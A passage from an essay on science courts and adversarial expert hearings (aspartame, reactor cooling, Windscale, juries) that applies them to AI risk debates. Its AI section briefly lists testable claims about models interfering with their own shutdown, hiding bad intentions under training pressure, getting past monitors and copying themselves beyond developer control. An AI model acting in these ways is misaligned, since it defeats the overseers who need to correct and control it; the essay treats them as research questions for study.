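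Marino and Becker's first list had the same fault. They claimed that very low-frequency fields can cause biological effects in people, that the fields from high-voltage lines are likely to do so, and that nobody can show that such effects are harmless. Experts who thought the lines were safe replied that "biological effects" could mean almost anything, that "likely" had no threshold, and that refuting the first claim would require proof that the fields could never have any effect.

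The exchange also corrected a mistake. Marino and Becker believed that one expert on the other side thought such weak fields could not have biological effects, but he told Mazur that he did not hold that view. The two sides had been involved in the same controversy for three years and had testified at the same hearings without ever comparing their positions point by point.

The revised list had four predictions that a study could prove wrong. Besides the one about growth near a 765-kilovolt line, they concerned biological stress, the working of the heart and nervous system, and behaviour. For all four, Marino and Becker named things to measure, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time.

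In 1993, Mazur remembered that the other side "generally found the revision much improved". The earlier account by Mazur and colleagues is less positive. Of the four experts who received the new list, two found it specific enough to disagree with and one didn't comment. The other still called it "almost impossible to judge" because the list of measurements was open-ended, so if height and weight showed nothing, Marino and Becker could always suggest measuring something else.

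The revision also had a drawback that Mazur doesn't discuss. Marino and Becker's original third claim, that nobody could show the effects to be harmless, was a bad scientific hypothesis but a good political argument. It implied that the utilities should have to prove the lines safe before building them. The second draft replaced this argument with a prediction that the critics would have to prove. The argument probably had to be removed, since the burden of proof is a matter of policy. But Casper could fairly have said that somebody clarifying the wording had shifted the burden from the utilities to the critics.

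Kantrowitz ran a few hearings at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Dartmouth College. They dealt with whether chemicals leaking from a waste dump at Love Canal, in New York State, had made residents ill, and with President Reagan's plan for a "Star Wars" missile defence in space. By Mazur's account, they ran much like college seminars, except that nobody could discuss policy. Students, professors and members of the public came to watch.

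Garfield, in *Contemplating a Science Court*, would have let the court rule on whether a space-based missile shield was technically feasible and what it would cost compared with the alternatives, and left politicians to decide whether to deploy one. But whether a shield is feasible depends on what it is for. Mandel (1986), in *Star Wars*, reports Carl Sagan's objection that even a shield that stopped 90% of missiles would let through enough to do unacceptable damage. Robert Jastrow, a supporter, thought even a modest defence would preserve America's ability to retaliate and so make a Soviet first strike less tempting. Sagan and Jastrow could have agreed on what share of missiles a shield would stop and still disagreed about whether it worked, so a court would have done better to ask about the share.

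The Dartmouth hearing on missile defence took place on 24 May 1985. Edward Gerry, a member of a team advising Reagan on the technology, faced Richard Garwin, a physicist and a leading critic. They agreed on fifteen statements, which left Kantrowitz "absolutely flabbergasted". He said it was also embarrassing, because the morning's agreement left "almost nothing to talk about" in the open session that afternoon.

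The count of fifteen agreed statements slightly overstates the extent of agreement. One was that the missile defence programme was exploring possible solutions to every countermeasure that critics had raised in public, which Garwin could accept while expecting all the solutions to fail. Others were more substantial. Gerry accepted that countermeasures were a fundamental problem for a high-performance defence, and that no defence could work if an enemy could place mines in space close enough to destroy its satellites. Mandel calls the agreed statements "hardly breakthrough propositions", but a member of Congress voting on the budget would have had good reason to want Gerry's concessions in writing.

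Mazur came to expect "no finding" on whatever was still in dispute at the end, but two things encouraged him. He and Kantrowitz had never had serious trouble isolating the questions of fact, and opposing experts disagreed about much less than anyone expected once they compared their positions.

The evidence for the first lesson is good enough. Critics had said that the separation couldn't be done, and a few successes are enough to refute that. The second is shakier, because it is a claim about what usually happens, based on a handful of trials described mostly by the people who ran them. In the Syracuse trial, the best documented of them, the only disagreement that clearly disappeared was about what an opponent believed. The four claims on the revised list were still in dispute. The participants in the university trials also had little to lose. Gerry could make a concession without affecting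 anybody's budget, and he might have been more careful if a vote in Congress had depended on it.

### Whether anyone needs to judge

Mazur expected "no finding" every time, so he wanted to drop the judges and leave the work to the referee. He thought this should satisfy critics who feared that a science court would become authoritarian.

A Washington lawyer, Don Scroggin, proposed almost the same thing in the 1970s, under the name "conflict-clarifying conference". As Martin describes it, each side would submit a paper setting out its data and reasoning. A referee would then supervise a joint paper in which the two sides described their disagreements in the same terms and explained why they couldn't resolve them. Scroggin wanted no verdict because he thought a scientific fact was, by definition, something generally agreed on, so anyone ruling on a disputed point would have to bring in values.

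One stubborn expert could stop anything from being a fact under Scroggin's definition. Mazur's argument is better, but it depends on the leftover claims always being unanswerable. His cases make that hard to know, because good data were always going to be scarce on long-term exposure to weak fields and on a missile defence that nobody had built. If one side denied that smoking causes lung cancer, that disagreement would be listed alongside the honest uncertainties, and readers would have no way to tell the two apart. A panel of judges could prevent this false balance.

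The organisers of Mazur's trials were already doing part of the judges' job. Mazur writes that it "always became apparent to us", meaning the organisers, that the remaining claims were unresolvable. Judging whether nobody knows the answer or one side is wrong takes expertise and neutrality, which are roughly the qualifications set out for judges in 1976. It therefore seems sensible to have a referee do most of the work and to keep a few judges for the claims that remain, even if they usually find the evidence inadequate.

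### Where arguments about AI part ways

Mazur needed the experts' cooperation to find out what they disagreed about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to do this without their cooperation, by analysing what people had already said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series that has included many prominent figures on both sides. They used episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

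Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each guest's arguments into premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, combined their answers. The models sorted the premises into definitions, statements of present fact, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. Where an argument didn't follow from what the guest had said, the models supplied the missing premise. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The process produced 1,943 conclusions. Of the 209 about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

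The models then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. On existential risk, 82% of these pairs had contradictory conclusions. For each contradictory pair, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
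|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Guests talked about present facts more than anything else, but were much more likely to disagree about causes and forecasts. They disagreed about values less often than the share of premises involving values would predict. An exception was AI companions, where values accounted for about a third of all disagreements, though there were too few arguments to be sure that this was more than chance.

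Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy stand at opposite ends of the published risk estimates, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, and thinks people will have their own AI assistants that block manipulative AI systems the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute to three questions: whether progress will be slow enough for safety work to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the past success of countermeasures is any guide when the first failure could be the last.

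If this is right, it bodes well for a hearing, since the main obstacle in Minnesota was that people wanted different things. But the finding calls for caution, because one interviewer chose the guests and they were discussing how dangerous AI is. If the topic had been whether to halt development, differences over how much risk is worth taking would presumably have come up more. The models also had to infer 42.5% of the value premises, which speakers had left unstated. Koçak and colleagues answer that experts in a months-long adversarial collaboration, who had plenty of time to bring up their values, also differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

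The Syracuse trial suggests another worry, that a language model filling in the missing steps of an argument could easily attribute to the speaker a view he doesn't hold. Marino and Becker made this mistake about one of their opponents despite having followed them for years, and a model can't write to the speaker to check. An analysis like this would be a useful first draft of the two sides' lists, but a referee would still need to show each list to the person whose views it describes.

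Koçak and colleagues say that research and critical tests can narrow causal disagreements. The biggest problem is that this is true of only some of these disagreements. The others are about cause and effect in systems that don't exist yet, and these are as far beyond present science as Weinberg's example of a reactor accident.

### One claim about AI, taken apart

Take the claim that advanced AI will probably escape human control. As it stands, it is no better than Marino and Becker's first list. "Advanced" has no threshold, "escape" and "control" could each mean several things, and "probably" covers everything from 51% to 99%. A referee would have to break it into statements like these:

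| Type | Example | Could anyone settle it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An AI system has escaped control if it is still running 30 days after its developer tried to shut it down. | Both sides can adopt it, but no evidence could prove it right. |
| Present fact | In a specified test, a named model interferes with its own shutdown in more than one run in a hundred. | Yes, by running the test. |
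| Testable prediction | If developers penalise a named model in training for admitting bad intentions, it will hide them more often. | Yes, by experiment. |
| Testable prediction | By the end of 2027, a model on public sale will get past a specified monitor in more than 5% of attempts. | Not yet, but both sides can agree on the terms now and check later. |
| Trans-scientific forecast | Safeguards that work on current systems will fail on systems that can outthink any human. | No. |
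| Value judgment | A 1% chance of losing control for good is too high a price for faster medical research. | No, and more evidence won't change that. |

The 30-day definition of escape favours the sceptics. Some people worry less about an AI that resists shutdown than about one that nobody dares to shut down because hospitals and banks depend on it. The definition would not count that as an escape. Casper's point about the agenda applies even to the definition of a single word. The referee could let each side propose a definition and have the judges answer the question under both.

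A hearing could take on the present facts and the experiment straight away. It might settle many of the present facts quickly, since the podcast guests rarely disagreed about them, and the list of agreed statements would be worth publishing by itself. But the list would have the same weakness as Cranor's tumour counts. Experts can agree on how many rats fell ill and still disagree completely about what this means for people. They can disagree just as much about what a model's behaviour in a test means for a far more capable successor, even when they agree on how the model behaved.

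So the hearing should also ask whether test results on today's models can predict how future models will behave. Developers have released several generations of models, and judges could examine whether safety tests on each one predicted the behavior of the next. If they mostly did, today's results are some guide to tomorrow's models. If they mostly didn't, today's results shouldn't reassure or alarm anyone very much. Past releases already provide evidence on this question, although a good record over several small steps would be weaker evidence about one enormous step.

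The trans-scientific forecast also gets a little easier if the referee divides it into two questions, as Weinberg divided the reactor accident. The first is whether anyone could stop an AI system that had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control and had money to rent more. The second is whether any system will ever get that far. Engineers can investigate some of the first question by instructing a model to attempt an escape from a replica of a company's network, provided the replica is isolated. They would still be testing only the escape routes they had thought of, and a more capable system might find others. On the second question, the judges could usefully do no more than record what each side thinks would count as evidence.

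Some value judgments can stay in the hearing under Mazur's rule. If both sides think that extinction would be terrible, nobody has to prove it. But people disagree about how much risk is acceptable in return for medical progress, so that question has to be left out. So does the argument that Marino and Becker lost in their second draft. Someone who wants developers to prove their systems safe and someone who wants critics to prove them dangerous could each claim to have won after the same inconclusive finding. The government could choose between these rules before the hearing, or ask the judges to say what would follow under each.

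## What cross-examination brought out in real technology hearings

American law requires the maker of a food additive to establish that it is safe, meaning that there is a reasonable certainty of no harm, so an inconclusive finding counts against the additive. When scientists argued over the sweetener aspartame in the 1970s, this existing rule gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a question that scientists could judge, and in 1980 the agency put it to three of them. Minnesota never got as far as a hearing, so the FDA's Public Board of Inquiry is probably the nearest thing to a working science court that any government has run. But the board mostly left out cross-examination by the other side, a feature Kantrowitz had added in 1975.

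### The aspartame board

GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the history. The FDA approved aspartame for dry foods in July 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist who studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected. They had a right to a trial-type hearing before an administrative judge, where the backlog was about six months. In 1975 they agreed to a board of scientists instead, then waited more than four years for it, mainly because an FDA task force had found problems in the animal studies done for the manufacturer, G.D. Searle, and the agency wanted the studies checked first.

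In 1978, while waiting and preparing for the hearing, Olney went through the animal studies in the FDA's files and counted 12 brain tumours among 320 rats that had eaten aspartame, and none among 120 that hadn't. The original objections had concerned brain damage, not cancer. FDA staff had reviewed Searle's studies before approving the sweetener and concluded that it was safe, but Olney had a reason to look again because he had a case to win.

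The board had to consider whether aspartame could contribute to brain damage, whether it could cause brain tumours in rats, and whether the FDA should allow it in food. The 1976 Task Force would have left the last question to somebody else. Searle, the objectors and the FDA's food bureau each nominated five scientists, and the head of the FDA picked one from each list.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* (1979), which is still in force, requires all participants to hand over factual documents on the issue before the first session, whether or not the documents help their case. A party that doesn't do so in good faith loses its right to a hearing. At the hearing, each side presents its case without interruption, and the board asks the questions. Opponents can comment briefly and suggest more questions, but they can ask their own only if the chairman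 thinks it will help.

The board heard three days of testimony and took eight months to decide. It agreed with Searle on brain damage, and the safety margin was large. According to FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), an adult would have to drink about 24 litres of an aspartame-sweetened beverage at one sitting to reach even the cautious limit for pregnant women.

The tumour question was much harder to settle. In the two-year study that worried Olney, the final count was 12 tumours in the treated rats and one in the untreated rats. If aspartame had no effect, a control group of that size would get one or none of the 13 tumours about 9% of the time. The result is suggestive, but it doesn't meet the 5% convention that Cranor describes.

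A substance that causes cancer usually causes more of it at higher doses. The four dose groups, from lowest to highest, had 4, 1, 5 and 2 tumours, with little apparent pattern. The board combined the two lower groups and the two higher ones, which gave totals of 5 and 7 tumours, and saw a possible trend. It also believed that two treated rats had died of tumours very young. It concluded that the studies didn't rule out a cancer risk, withdrew the FDA's approval and asked for more animal tests.

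UPI (1987) reports that the vote was 3–0, so the judges nominated by Searle and the food bureau both voted against the side that chose them. One case doesn't prove much, but it is some evidence against the critics who thought nobody could find unbiased judges.

Searle and the food bureau then found mistakes in the board's decision. The two rats that had supposedly died at 8 and 16 weeks had died at about 69 and 76 weeks, so their tumours weren't early. Merging the dose groups was also poor statistics, because the more ways someone groups the same data, the likelier a false pattern becomes. The parties saw the board's reasoning only after it had withdrawn the approval. If the board had shown them a draft, somebody would probably have corrected the rats' ages within a day.

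Arthur Hull Hayes, a pharmacologist who had run the FDA for less than three months, had to decide whether to uphold the verdict. Five members of an internal panel advised him on the tumours. They agreed the board had made errors, but three of the five didn't think Searle's studies had ruled out brain tumours. One of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, called the rat data "worrisome" in an internal memo.

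The panel's statisticians also faced a version of Weinberg's mouse problem. They calculated that the studies had only a 27.9% chance of detecting a 5% increase in the tumour rate. A 90% chance would have required 320 rats of each sex at each dose, but the two-year study had 40. Two other panel members later told GAO that the enormous doses made up for the small number of rats.

Hayes overturned the board's decision in July 1981. His best argument was about how often untreated rats of this strain develop brain tumours. The board had relied on published rates below 1%, which made Searle's untreated rats look suspiciously prone to tumours. Hayes pointed out that 8 of 368 rats at the National Cancer Institute had tumours, almost the same rate as the 7 of 356 among Searle's untreated rats. He also cited a Japanese study that Searle had submitted after the board's decision, although he admitted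 that the other participants hadn't had a chance to criticise it. A lawyer on his own panel thought he couldn't rely on the study, and Hayes said he didn't need to. Even so, opponents have less reason to trust a hearing if whoever makes the final decision can add evidence afterwards.

GAO found no sign that anyone had pressed Hayes to approve aspartame. His conclusion and the board's both seem defensible. Hayes and the board disagreed partly about the rat evidence, but also about how much doubt is compatible with a "reasonable certainty" of safety. Congress had specified who bore the burden of proof but not how much proof was required.

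Later experts haven't settled the general question either. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) labelled aspartame "possibly carcinogenic to humans", and FDA (2023) disagreed. FDLI's *The Curious Case of Aspartame* (2024) describes how the two bodies read the same studies of people differently, with the FDA citing "significant shortcomings" in them. The two bodies disagreed without any hearing, so the board's format probably didn't cause the experts' disagreement in 1980.

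The board also declined to ask the questions a cross-examiner would probably have asked first. Olney and Turner wanted it to examine how well Searle had carried out its studies. They had a photograph of rat feed containing large chunks of a chemical that aspartame breaks down into, which suggested the rats could have eaten around the chunks. The board replied that it couldn't undertake "a retrospective quality inspection" of all the studies, and that the auditors had already dealt with the matter.

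Hayes later dismissed the photograph, saying that the feed in it was for stability tests and never went to the rats. If so, one question to a Searle witness could have cleared this up in public. Critics never accepted that the audits had resolved the problem. The University of Sussex's *Food chemical safety* still presents documents as evidence that the tests were unreliable and that Searle covered this up.

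In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff (1993) credits the board with pinpointing where the scientists disagreed, but thinks it did little to guide policy because it kept the science too separate from the decision. The credit seems deserved, but the criticism is odd, because the FDA had directly asked the board whether to allow the sweetener, and the board's answer would have been binding if Hayes hadn't overturned it. The bigger problem was that the board based its policy decision on a flawed scientific analysis, which gave Hayes good reasons to reject both.

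### The reactor cooling hearings

The aspartame board had independent judges and very little cross-examination. Eight years earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, had held a hearing with extensive cross-examination but no independent judges.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency systems have to flood the core before the fuel melts. Nobody had tested this on a full-size reactor, and small-scale tests in Idaho had gone badly. The AEC relied mostly on computer models, and in 1971 it issued interim rules for deciding whether a plant's emergency cooling was good enough.

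Opponents first raised the problem when individual plants applied for licences, but they didn't get far. In one case, the licensing board rejected 17 of their 31 objections and treated about ten others as challenges to the AEC's general rules that only the Commission might take up. The AEC then opened a national hearing on the rules in January 1972.

*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) describes a hearing in which the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and a consortium of eighteen utilities opposed sixty citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists gave the citizens' groups technical help. The panel consisted of AEC employees, so the agency was judging a challenge to its own rules.

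Daniel Ford was an economist by training, and Henry Kendall was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one licensing hearing, the opponents' lawyer asked for Ford's help in cross-examining witnesses on emergency cooling, according to a transcript published by the NRC, the AEC's successor. This division of labour is sensible because a good barrister knows how to pin down an evasive witness but may not notice that a fluent technical answer is wrong.

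The national hearing revealed that many of the AEC's own experts had doubts that didn't appear in its published papers. Internal memos showed that members of the regulatory staff had questioned whether the models were good enough to use for licensing reactors. Engineers from Weinberg's laboratory at Oak Ridge said under questioning that they didn't share the agency's confidence, and named colleagues who felt the same way.

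None of these people had discovered anything new for the hearing. Their managers already knew about some of the doubts, or could have learned about them by asking. The hearing let outsiders learn about them too. A panel of distinguished scientists reviewing the published papers could easily have missed the doubts, because the papers gave the agency's position and the doubts were in memos and in people's heads.

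In December 1973 the AEC issued stricter rules. Among other changes, it lowered the temperature limit for the fuel's metal casing in a calculated accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and required more cautious assumptions in the models. Ford and Kendall call the hearing a "watershed event" in reactor safety policy, but they were on one side of it, so the new rules are better evidence of its effect than their description. The change doesn't prove that the critics were right about the physics, because an agency under public pressure may tighten a rule that was already adequate.

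The hearing was also exhausting, with about six months of sessions spread over a year and a half, 20,000 pages of transcript and a similar quantity of written documents. Ford and Kendall wrote their book partly because hardly anyone could be expected to read the full record. Lawyers who studied regulation were already worried about hearings like this. In *Alternatives to Administrative Trial-Type Hearings*, Boyer discusses signs that trial-type proceedings on complex scientific and economic questions might collapse.

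### Windscale and Sizewell B

Britain held its hearings in front of someone more independent. In 1977 state-owned British Nuclear Fuels wanted to build a plant at Windscale, in north-west England, to extract plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. The government took the planning decision away from the local council and ordered a public inquiry.

The inquiry had to consider whether Britain should reprocess this kind of fuel at all, whether Windscale was the right place, and whether the plant should be big enough to take foreign fuel too. These questions were only partly scientific, since they included whether Britain should earn money from other countries' nuclear waste as well as how much radiation the plant would release.

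Roger Parker, a High Court judge, presided over the Windscale inquiry, with a radiation biologist and a chemical engineer as his assessors. The hearings ran from 14 June to 4 November (Parker 1978, *The Windscale Inquiry*). They took 100 days and may have been the most expensive review of a single nuclear policy that any country had yet held. Barristers questioned the witnesses, and an inspector at such an inquiry can order people to attend and bring documents. The assessors knew more about the technical evidence than Parker did, but they asked few questions directly, according to a review in the IAEA Bulletin by Greenhalgh, a former director of the British Nuclear Forum.

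Parker recommended approval, and Parliament agreed in 1978. People remember the inquiry more for its length and its verdict than for anything a barrister got a witness to admit. One hostile review, *Windscale Report*, said that Parker's account bore little relationship to the proceedings and was a one-sided defence of nuclear power.

That may be unfair to Parker, but it points to a weakness in having one person listen for 100 days and then write the report. Most people will read only the report, so a concession or good objection brought out in cross-examination will have little effect if the report omits it. The list of agreed statements in the 1976 science court would have helped, since both sides would have approved its wording before anyone decided who had won.

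Wynne makes a deeper criticism in *Rationality and Ritual*. He sees the inquiry as a ritual in which the organisers took its rules and scope for granted and then treated the outcome as the product of reason. This is close to Casper's complaint about the science court. Somebody who didn't trust British Nuclear Fuels to run a dangerous plant honestly for decades could be asked for evidence that a particular pipe would leak, and would look unreasonable for having none. But it is hard to see how a hearing could work without rules about scope. The criticism is strongest when one side alone has set them, or when the judge presents a narrow technical finding as if it settled every objection.

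The inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed reactor on England's east coast, was even longer. The inspector, Frank Layfield, sat for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985, again with expert assessors, and eventually recommended approval. The electricity board that wanted the reactor could afford lawyers and engineers throughout. The objectors got no public money for their cases and had to choose which days to attend.

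Unequal funding matters more in a hearing than in a written review. A referee can read a volunteer's short submission as carefully as a utility's long one, but a volunteer who can't afford to attend on day 200 can't ask follow-up questions that day. A hearing that relies on the parties to search for evidence needs to fund the poorer party's search, or its findings will partly reflect the parties' budgets. For AI, that would probably mean public money for the critics who face large companies.

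### Getting at the files

Olney's tumour count came from the FDA's files, and the doubts about reactor cooling came partly from internal memos. In both cases the questioner did well because of documents the other side held. If Ford's side had seen only published reports, it could still have asked the AEC's witnesses whether anyone at the agency disagreed, but nobody could have contradicted a vague answer.

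The rules for the FDA's boards would have required the disclosure of only some of this evidence. They cover factual documents, favourable and unfavourable, but exempt internal memos that reflect how an agency reached its position. Rat data would have to be disclosed, but a worried engineer's memo, of the kind that mattered so much in the reactor hearings, might not. The exemption has a real purpose, since people may stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to be read out in public, but it also keeps some of the most revealing evidence hidden.

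In a hearing on AI, the equivalent of the rat data would be a developer's full test results, including those it decided not to publish. The equivalent of the engineer's memo would be a message in which an employee says the tests don't measure what the company claims. If the judges could demand neither, both sides would mostly argue about papers that everyone could already read. A few documents might explain how to misuse a model, and the judges would have to read those in private.

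The FDA's penalty for hiding documents is also weaker than it looks. A party that breaks the agency's rules loses its right to a hearing, which deters only parties that want one. Searle had a strong reason to cooperate because it couldn't sell aspartame without the FDA's permission. But an AI company that doesn't need permission to release a model could refuse to hand over its files, lose its place at the hearing and carry on as before. The winning side in a dispute, which Mazur described as reluctant to take part, usually also holds the files. A hearing on AI would therefore need either the legal power to order disclosure or a decision at stake that the company cared about.

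### Do opposed advocates find more?

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". *Cross Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) quotes him and contrasts this tradition with continental European courts, where the judge asks most of the questions. Supporters of cross-examination, and of more recent proposals for a "red team" to attack mainstream climate science, hope that an opponent will look harder for mistakes than a neutral person would.

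In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker tested in the laboratory whether adversarial presentation reduces the effect of prejudice. In one experiment, participants judged an assault case, some after reading about similar cases that led them to expect a guilty verdict. All of them then heard the same facts, either from two opposed advocates or from one neutral presenter. The earlier cases had less influence on those who heard two advocates. Adversarial presentation may therefore help judges who arrive with a mild prejudice, which would be useful if the best judges available for an AI hearing had already formed a view.

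*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) reported another experiment, on the search for evidence. Law students investigated a case by acquiring facts one at a time. Some worked for one of the two parties and others for the court. The experimenters controlled how many of the facts favoured each party, so they knew what a fair summary of the evidence would look like.

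Students who worked for a party searched harder than students who worked for the court mainly when the first facts they found were bad for their client. Olney did roughly the same when he objected to aspartame for one reason and kept looking until he found another. But because the side with the weaker case searched harder, the evidence that reached the judge looked more evenly balanced than it was.

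False balance can therefore arise even if nobody lies and the judge treats both sides identically. Extra searching is needed when a position looks weak only because few people have investigated it, but if the position is wrong, the search will just turn up more weak evidence in its favour. A judge can partly correct for this by asking each side how many studies it looked at to find the ones it presents.

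Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book on these experiments, called it "a bold attempt" to find out which system serves justice better. It was too bold, because students who spend an hour or so on an invented case with a fixed set of facts are very different from engineers arguing about a reactor, where nobody knows what a fair summary would be. Thibaut and Walker also found that people tended to think adversarial procedure was fairer, even when they lost. This finding seems more likely to carry over to real hearings, and would matter if the losers had to live with the result.

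In 1978, Thibaut and Walker argued that adversarial procedure is best for conflicts of interest, in which the parties want different shares of something, and that a neutral decision-maker who controls the investigation should settle disputes about what is true. If they were right, Kantrowitz chose the wrong procedure for the scientific half of his mixed decisions.

The argument for a neutral investigator seems too simple for disputes like the one over reactor cooling. It works if the investigator wants to find the truth and can get the evidence. The Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to be that investigator, but it also had an interest in building reactors. Disputes about AI risk are about facts, but they also involve conflicting interests, because the people with the most evidence often work for companies with a great deal of money at stake.

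Economists who compare the two systems usually expect adversarial procedure to reduce mistaken decisions but waste more resources, because each side spends heavily to outdo the other (theory summarised in Guerra, Massenot and colleagues, 2022). The 20,000 pages on reactor cooling fit the prediction about waste well. It is harder to tell whether the adversarial format also reduced mistakes, since nobody repeated the hearing with a neutral investigator.

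### Advocates who select and committees that smooth over

The most obvious objection to advocates is that they are trying to win. They pick the studies and experts that help their side, and have no duty to mention that most of the field disagrees. Cross-examination is supposed to expose this, but it can also make a good scientist look evasive, because honest experts tend to qualify their answers and a skilled questioner can make "I'd want to see more data" sound like an admission.

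Jasanoff adds that adversarial proceedings harden disagreements and leave out views that belong to neither side. She prefers negotiation, and her best example is the FDA's review of sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe allergic reactions. A panel of experts first thought that warning labels would be enough. It then held a public meeting, without cross-examination, with consumer groups, food companies and scientists. The meeting persuaded the panel to recommend a ban on some uses, such as on fresh vegetables at salad bars. The FDA agreed, and hardly anybody complained.

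This is good evidence that a hearing doesn't always need advocates. But Jasanoff measures the panel's success by how little opposition there was, and people can accept a wrong answer. Her other example of success has the same problem. The Environmental Protection Agency's scientific advisers came to support its methods for assessing ozone once the agency stopped insisting on a strict line between science and policy and started negotiating with them. As she says, the agency had also improved its methods, so it is hard to know how much the negotiating contributed.

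The history of the ozone rules also provides one of the best arguments for using advocates. In an earlier review, the agency's official advisers found fault with its evidence, so the agency set up a second committee under a more sympathetic scientist and consulted that one instead. A minister who received only the second committee's advice would not have known that the first disagreed, but an opposing advocate would have quickly pointed it out.

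Committees can also hide disagreement without anyone intending to. Members usually want a report they can all sign, and the easiest way to get one is to drop the sentences that somebody objects to. Three of the five advisers on tumours had doubts about aspartame, but the public got a single decision signed by Hayes. GAO and UPI were still reporting new details of the split six years later.

A committee could fix some of this by publishing dissents, and the rules for the FDA's boards allow any member to write one. That only helps if a member disagrees, which depends on who chose the members. The case for using advocates is therefore strongest when the body that picks the experts also has a stake in the answer. When that body has no stake and the experts are willing to talk to each other, something like the sulfite panel will probably be faster and do less damage.

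### Questioning the experts together

Australian courts have developed a procedure, called concurrent evidence or informally "hot-tubbing", that keeps the opposed experts but makes their testimony less theatrical. Before the hearing, the experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. They then give evidence side by side. The judge takes them through the disagreements one at a time, and they can answer and question each other. The lawyers also get a turn, but they no longer control the whole conversation. English civil courts adopted a version of the procedure in 2013.

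The joint statement serves much the same purpose as the list Mazur wanted from his referee. The live session also lets opposing experts answer the same question together and respond to each other directly, which neither Mazur's list nor ordinary cross-examination allows. In a trial, one expert may testify on Monday and the opposing expert on Thursday, each answering a lawyer who only half understands the subject. If Searle's expert and Olney had sat together, the judges could have asked them both for the normal tumour rate in this strain of rat. Searle's expert could have said immediately that some of the older studies had examined organs under a microscope only if they already looked abnormal, and Olney could have answered that point. Instead, the dispute over the normal rate continued for another year and a half through written rebuttals and an internal panel.

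The format should suit some questions about AI, such as whether a safety test measures what its designers say it does. Two people who understand the test can often identify their real disagreement in a few exchanges, while a lawyer might need hours. But a confident expert can dominate a hesitant one, and experts who know each other professionally may be too polite to say that a colleague's work is bad. The judge also has to follow the discussion well enough to lead it, which is hard for a non-specialist. And the experts can only discuss evidence they have seen, so someone would still have to obtain the developer's unpublished results beforehand.

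## How well jurors and other lay judges weigh opposed experts

American courts regularly ask people with no scientific training to decide which of two experts to believe. In the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, for instance, juries had to decide whether it had caused the plaintiffs' cancer, and some found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, recalls that the judge Learned Hand saw the basic problem in 1901, which is that courts call experts because jurors don't know the subject and then ask those same jurors to choose between the experts.

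A hearing on AI risk would have this problem if its judges came from the general public, and a milder version if they came from adjacent scientific fields. Psychologists and lawyers have studied juries for decades, so there is plenty of evidence on how serious the problem is.

### What a jury gets to hear

A jury hears only the experts a judge allows to testify. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that federal judges must check that the science behind expert testimony is reliable and relevant. Many judges had previously asked only whether scientists in the field generally accepted the science. Under *Daubert*, a judge can also ask whether a test could prove the theory false, whether other scientists have reviewed the research, and how often the method gives wrong answers.

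Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling an expert to show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts and comes from reliable methods, and that the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The phrase "more likely than not" was added in December 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the rules committee's reporter, explains that many courts had been admitting weak testimony and leaving the jury to decide how much its faults mattered.

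The reporter also wanted to stop experts from sounding more certain than their methods allow. He had found forensic experts doing this in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases. But the Justice Department opposed an explicit ban, and some committee members feared endless arguments over whether an expert could say "definitely". The committee settled for a small change requiring judges to compare the opinion itself with what the method can support.

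Under this rule, a jury would probably never hear a bare estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates would both fail, because neither comes from a method with a known record of accuracy on such questions. An expert could still testify about how a particular model behaved in a particular test. The organisers of a hearing on AI could reasonably borrow the rule, although it would exclude the testimony that the public most wants to hear.

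Once the judge has admitted the experts, each side presents its own and cross-examines the other's. The parties have much control over what the jury learns. *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* describes how a party that dislikes one expert's opinion can hire another, usually without the other side or the jury finding out. At the end of the trial, the judge explains the law and the standard of proof, and the jurors deliberate in private. The Supreme Court expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions to protect jurors from any bad science the judge admitted.

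In 2001 Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 American state judges that bears on how well judges can spot bad science. Only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, and about as few understood error rates, although *Daubert* mentions both. Hans cites a more recent finding that about 7% of federal judges earned a college degree in science or technology.

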